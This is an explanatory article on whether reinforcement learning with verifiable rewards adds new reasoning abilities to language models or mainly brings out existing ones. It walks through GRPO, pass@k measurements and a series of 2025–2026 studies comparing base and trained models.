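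Instruction tuning seems to partly hide and partly remove a model's ability to choose randomly. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one response, all the models spread their choices more evenly, and three of the four large tuned models came closer to an even spread than the base model. But the tuned models did this by avoiding repeats. Ten truly random numbers from 0 to 10 most often include three repeats. The base model's sequences also most often had three, while the tuned models' sequences most often had none.

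## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or select existing ones?

Instruction tuning and RLHF mostly change how a model uses abilities it already has. Many people expected more from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Programs that learned to play Go by trial and error found strategies nobody had taught them, and RLVR also trains a model on its own attempts. But a Go program can start from random play, while a language model starts with what it learned in pre-training. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether RLVR adds to those abilities or only makes the model give its best answers more often.

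### How RLVR changes a model

Many open RLVR projects use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm calculates how far each reward is above or below the group's average. This is the answer's advantage.
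4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly.

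If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model is therefore least likely to learn from the problems on which it most needs to improve. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about one in 13 groups of eight answers will contain a right one, so training can gradually reinforce it. If the model solves the problem once in a million attempts, training would need about 125,000 groups to find one right answer.

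A model can still get better at a problem it never solves in training, because it uses the same weights for every problem. Practice on easier problems might raise the chance of solving a hard one from one in a million to one in a hundred. Much of the disagreement about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) concerns how often this happens.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had trained by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without any instruction tuning first. During training the model began to write longer solutions, check its own work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. Many people concluded that reinforcement learning had taught it to reflect.

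Later that year, Liu and others reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that DeepSeek's base model already produced text reflecting on its answers before any reinforcement learning. If so, the training made an existing behavior more common.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give an example from Qwen2.5-7B, another base model, which was asked how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. Its first calculation gave −88/3. It then wrote that the number of residents cannot be negative, so there must be an error, and started again. Its second attempt ended in the equation 900 = 1924, which it also rejected, and its third gave the right answer, 73. Yue and colleagues chose this solution by hand from a large number of samples, so it shows only that the base model can reflect in this way,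 not how often it does.

### What pass@k measures

To find out what a model can do at its best, researchers let it try each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

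A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

A base model might solve each of two test problems 1% of the time. After training, it might solve one of them 90% of the time and never solve the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45 |
| 8 | 8 | 50 |
| 64 | 47 | 50 |
| 256 | 92 | 50 |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants a single answer. If each model gets 70 or more attempts, the base model is more likely to find a solution, because training has made one problem easy and the other harder.

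Pass@k measures whether a model can produce a right answer within k attempts, but a user benefits from one right answer among 256 only if they can recognise it. In mathematics, a model may also guess the right number after faulty reasoning, and more attempts make a lucky guess more likely.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare open models with versions trained with RLVR. In mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion to 32 billion. The main trained versions came from another project, which had run GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without solved examples. This put the base models at a disadvantage, since without examples they often wrote badly formatted or meaningless answers.

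The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. The starting models also overtook their trained versions in tests of programming and of mathematics with images, though these starting models had already had instruction tuning or other training.

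To see how the gap develops, the researchers ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. These are the percentages of problems solved with 1 and with 256 attempts:

| GRPO training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
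| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain at k = 1 on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when the model lost less than a point at k = 256. Over the next 300 steps, it gained only 3 points at k = 1 and lost more than 4 at k = 256.

The base model didn't always come out ahead. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on MATH500, an easier test, all six left the model slightly better than the base model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On the new competition problems, three of the six matched the base model or beat it by at most 0.6 points. So RLVR doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but none of the six algorithms widened it much, although all of them more than doubled accuracy at k = 1.

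### Were the base models guessing?

To check whether the base models had reached the right answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model and the trained model each had 25 such problems. At least one solution used correct reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. On AIME 2024, a difficult math competition, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

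Such checks are hard to do well. Yue and colleagues print the solution about the 900 residents as correct, but it contains two arithmetic mistakes. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The second mistake cancels the first. The method is sound, but a program that checks only the final answer would reward the mistakes too. The curves also crossed on programming problems, which give cleaner evidence because a wrong program seldom passes a full set of tests.

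Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In the sample of programming problems they list, the trained model solved 20, one of which its starting model had not solved.

### The contrast with distillation

In distillation, developers train a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained on solutions from R1. The distilled model beat the base model by a clear margin at every value of k.

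The likely reason is that RLVR can reinforce only what the model itself has written, and answers very different from its typical ones are usually wrong. A teacher can provide methods that the student would almost never produce. This doesn't mean supervised training is better at creating abilities in general, since a model trained on its own filtered answers would also get no methods from outside.

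### Solutions the model stops starting

A trained model that no longer solves a problem may have lost the necessary skill, or it may have stopped trying the approach that works. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used the puzzle Countdown to distinguish these possibilities. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so the researchers knew which ones the model was missing.

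Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B and, at several points during training, sampled 320 answers to each of 150 new puzzles. Coverage is the average share of a puzzle's possible solutions that the model found.

| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

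Pass@256 rose steeply, then fell, but ended above the base model's. The early rise is not good evidence of new arithmetic skill, because fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid format. The later fall happened after the model had learned the format.

Zhou and Li then supplied the first number and operation of a solution, such as "4 ×", and let the model continue. For solutions the final model seldom started, this raised its success rate from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same help, the model from step 50 reached only 11.3%. So the final model had become better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them, which means the solutions had become latent in the sense used earlier.

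Zhou and Li easily recovered part of the lost variety by blending the later layers of a late version of the model with those from step 50, which raised coverage by 37% without lowering pass@1. On longer math problems, however, the model also had more trouble finishing solutions, so a hint about the first step would probably help less.

### Similar gains with bad rewards or no training

If RLVR mainly brings out existing abilities, a reward might help even when it contains no information about mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and others, 2025) reported that Qwen models improved on mathematics tests when the reward was random or favoured wrong answers. A random reward has no information about which methods work, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. The same rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama. Many experiments in the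 wider debate use Qwen, so their results may not apply to other models.

Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning may come from how a model presents its answers. In most mathematics tests the model must put its final answer in a marked box, and a checking program may reject a correct answer that appears elsewhere. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted a response as correct if any of its boxes contained the right answer, and the base model's scores rose on every test.

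Karan and Du (2025) went further in *Reasoning with Sampling* and left out the training. They changed only how they drew answers from the base model, favouring complete answers to which the model itself gave a high probability. Formally, they sampled from

new probability ∝ (base probability)^α, with α greater than 1

If there were only two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, setting α = 4 would make the first about five times as likely as the second and raise its probability to 0.84. Nobody can list all possible texts, so the method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses the probabilities to decide whether to keep each change. On several tests of mathematics, programming and science, its results nearly matched or beat those of a model trained with GRPO. The method takes much more computation per answer, but it needs no verifier and no change to the weights.

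Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for problems that only the trained model could solve. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, and that its RLVR-trained version got right. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, which solved 23.5% of the problems with one attempt, 78% with eight and all 29 with 64.

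Du and colleagues also examined what changed inside a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Short RLVR training mostly strengthened internal features for arithmetic signs, step breaks and the markers around formulas. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format changed much less. When they added the strengthened features to the internal vectors of the model before RLVR, without changing its weights, 19.2% of its answers were correct and in the required format.

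After another 2,000 training steps, the share of correct answers in any format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. It could also be a gain in reliability on problems the model could already solve occasionally, since accuracy with one attempt would rise in either case.

### Gains hidden by losses

A fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has gained nothing, because it may solve new problems while losing more of the old ones. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary RLVR practically guarantees such losses. If the model gets one of eight answers right, its chance of success is probably around 1 in 8, and its pass@256 on that problem is then

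1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 0.999999999999999

Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't raise its pass@256. It can also reduce the variety of the model's answers, which hurts performance on problems that require an unusual approach.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. By the end, 64% of the training was on problems where the model got at least seven of eight answers right, up from 16%. Between the 5th and the 20th pass, accuracy on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

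They also tracked individual problems from three tests. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of them. After two passes through the training set, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once, but by the end of training it solved 38. By then it also failed 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve, so it solved 114 fewer problems overall.

Some of the 38 gains are surely luck. If a model's small chance of solving a problem hasn't changed, a single right answer across the two tests of 256 attempts is equally likely to fall in either test. Five right answers would all fall in the later test only 3% of the time. Of the 38 problems, 17 had at least two right answers and only three had at least five. The evidence that RLVR enabled the model to solve new problems is strong for only a few of them, though more had at least five right answers at some earlier point in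 training.

In another experiment, the researchers trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. GRPO would learn nothing from these, but their algorithm gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so it could push the model away from them. On two difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's. But the base model might still have been able to solve the training problems. A model with an even chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts will fail all of its first eight about 98% of the time.

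Chen and colleagues turned this into a training method that concentrates on problems with few or no successes. On three of four tests, it kept pass@256 within half a point of the base model's while raising accuracy by 9 to 13 points. On the fourth, AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is three more problems solved. These results are stronger evidence that RLVR can avoid shrinking the range of problems a model can solve than that it can greatly expand that range.

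### Practising single steps

A model might also solve new problems by getting better at the steps they share with easier ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a problem with five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or about one attempt in six.

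To test this, Wang and colleagues invented systems of calculation that were unlikely to appear in any training text. In one, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and the model adds two groups of letters position by position, starting again from A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

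The starting models failed some chains in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these chains at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%. Training included no chains, so the models must already have had some ability to carry out steps in sequence, which became useful once they got better at the individual steps.

This is a real gain, but the starting models may have been closer to success than 128 failures suggest. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 would solve the problem at least once in 27% of tests with 128 attempts and in 91% of tests with 1,000. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, because the algorithm maximises the average reward and doesn't protect any particular skill.

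In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and others (2025) tested whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills. They first taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two operations in a row. The model got better at new pairs and at longer chains, which it had not practised. Supervised training on the same kind of combined problems did not have this effect. Earlier work on pre-training had shown that abilities can appear when their component skills combine. In this experiment, the model already had the component skills before reinforcement learning, and it learned from rewards how to use them together.

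### Longer training and help from a teacher

In 2025, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia published ProRL, a method that runs reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. They reported that the model learned to solve some problems that its starting model had failed at every attempt. This conflicts with the steady narrowing in Yue and colleagues' 450-step run, so the number of steps alone can't explain what happens. ProRL also used a wider range of tasks and measures to keep the model's answers varied. Its starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the result applies to a distilled model, not a plain base model.

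In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues drew up to 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 with ordinary RLVR.

This result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because the teacher's solutions introduced methods from outside the model. But the model may need very little outside help. After training on a few dozen solutions, it can occasionally solve some problems it never solved before, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes.

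### What would count as a new ability?

Researchers in this debate often agree about the measurements but mean different things by "new". In the strictest sense, a solution is new only if the base model could never have produced it. Almost no solution meets this standard, because a language model gives some probability to every sequence of tokens. As Yue and colleagues note, even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof.

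More practically, "new" can mean that the base model can't produce the solution within a fixed number of attempts. This can be measured, but the answer depends on the number. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a researcher would probably call the ability new after 128 attempts but almost certainly call it old after 10,000.

Others count an ability as new if the model has learned to combine familiar parts successfully. A child who can multiply single digits and add still has to learn long multiplication, and most people would call that a new skill. Yuan et al. provide the best evidence for new abilities in this sense. The evidence from Wang et al. is weaker because their models only had to get better at the parts.

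Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a definition built on practical limits. A model's "accessible support" is everything it can produce within a given budget of sampling, search and training. Training *elicits* an ability if it raises the probability of something inside this set, and *creates* one if it brings in something from outside. They distinguish four cases:

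1. The model already does the task reliably, and training makes it more consistent.
2. The model succeeds rarely, and training makes success common.
3. Success requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling practically never reaches it.
4. The model has no usable starting point and needs new information.

RLVR with a penalty for moving away from the starting model only reweights that model's answers, so on its own it works best on problems the model already solves sometimes. The 29 problems in Du and colleagues' study are of this kind. Li and Liu expect that getting past a series of unlikely steps will require something more, such as rewards for intermediate steps, a search that keeps promising partial solutions, or tools that return new information. Wang and colleagues' training on single operations fits this expectation well, because it rewarded the model for each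 kind of step separately.

Li and Liu also argue that whether training creates an ability or elicits an existing one depends on where the candidate answers come from, not on which algorithm is used. For example, supervised training on a stronger model's solutions can create an ability, and reinforcement learning can merely elicit one. They ran no experiments, though, and offer no standard way to measure accessible support, so two researchers with different budgets could still classify the same result differently.

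The distinction also matters less to users than to theorists. Raising a success rate from 1% to 90% is elicitation by this definition, but it can make an unusable model useful, especially for tasks where nobody can check hundreds of answers.

### How much this says about frontier models

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and most training runs were short. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps and Chen and colleagues for 140. Most tasks were mathematics problems with a single final answer. Many of the starting models were also unusually well prepared. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, had already received extra pre-training on mathematical text, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to add.

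Frontier developers train larger models for longer, on more varied tasks. During training, their models can also run programs, read the results and try again, which gives them information the base model did not have. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and name longer training and this kind of interaction as ways to exceed the base model's abilities.

The strongest evidence would come from giving a frontier reasoning model's base model thousands of attempts at problems that the reasoning model can solve. Most frontier developers don't release their base models, so outsiders can't run this test. The results from small models make it likely that RLVR largely elicits existing abilities in frontier systems too, but they don't rule out that enough RLVR also creates new ones.
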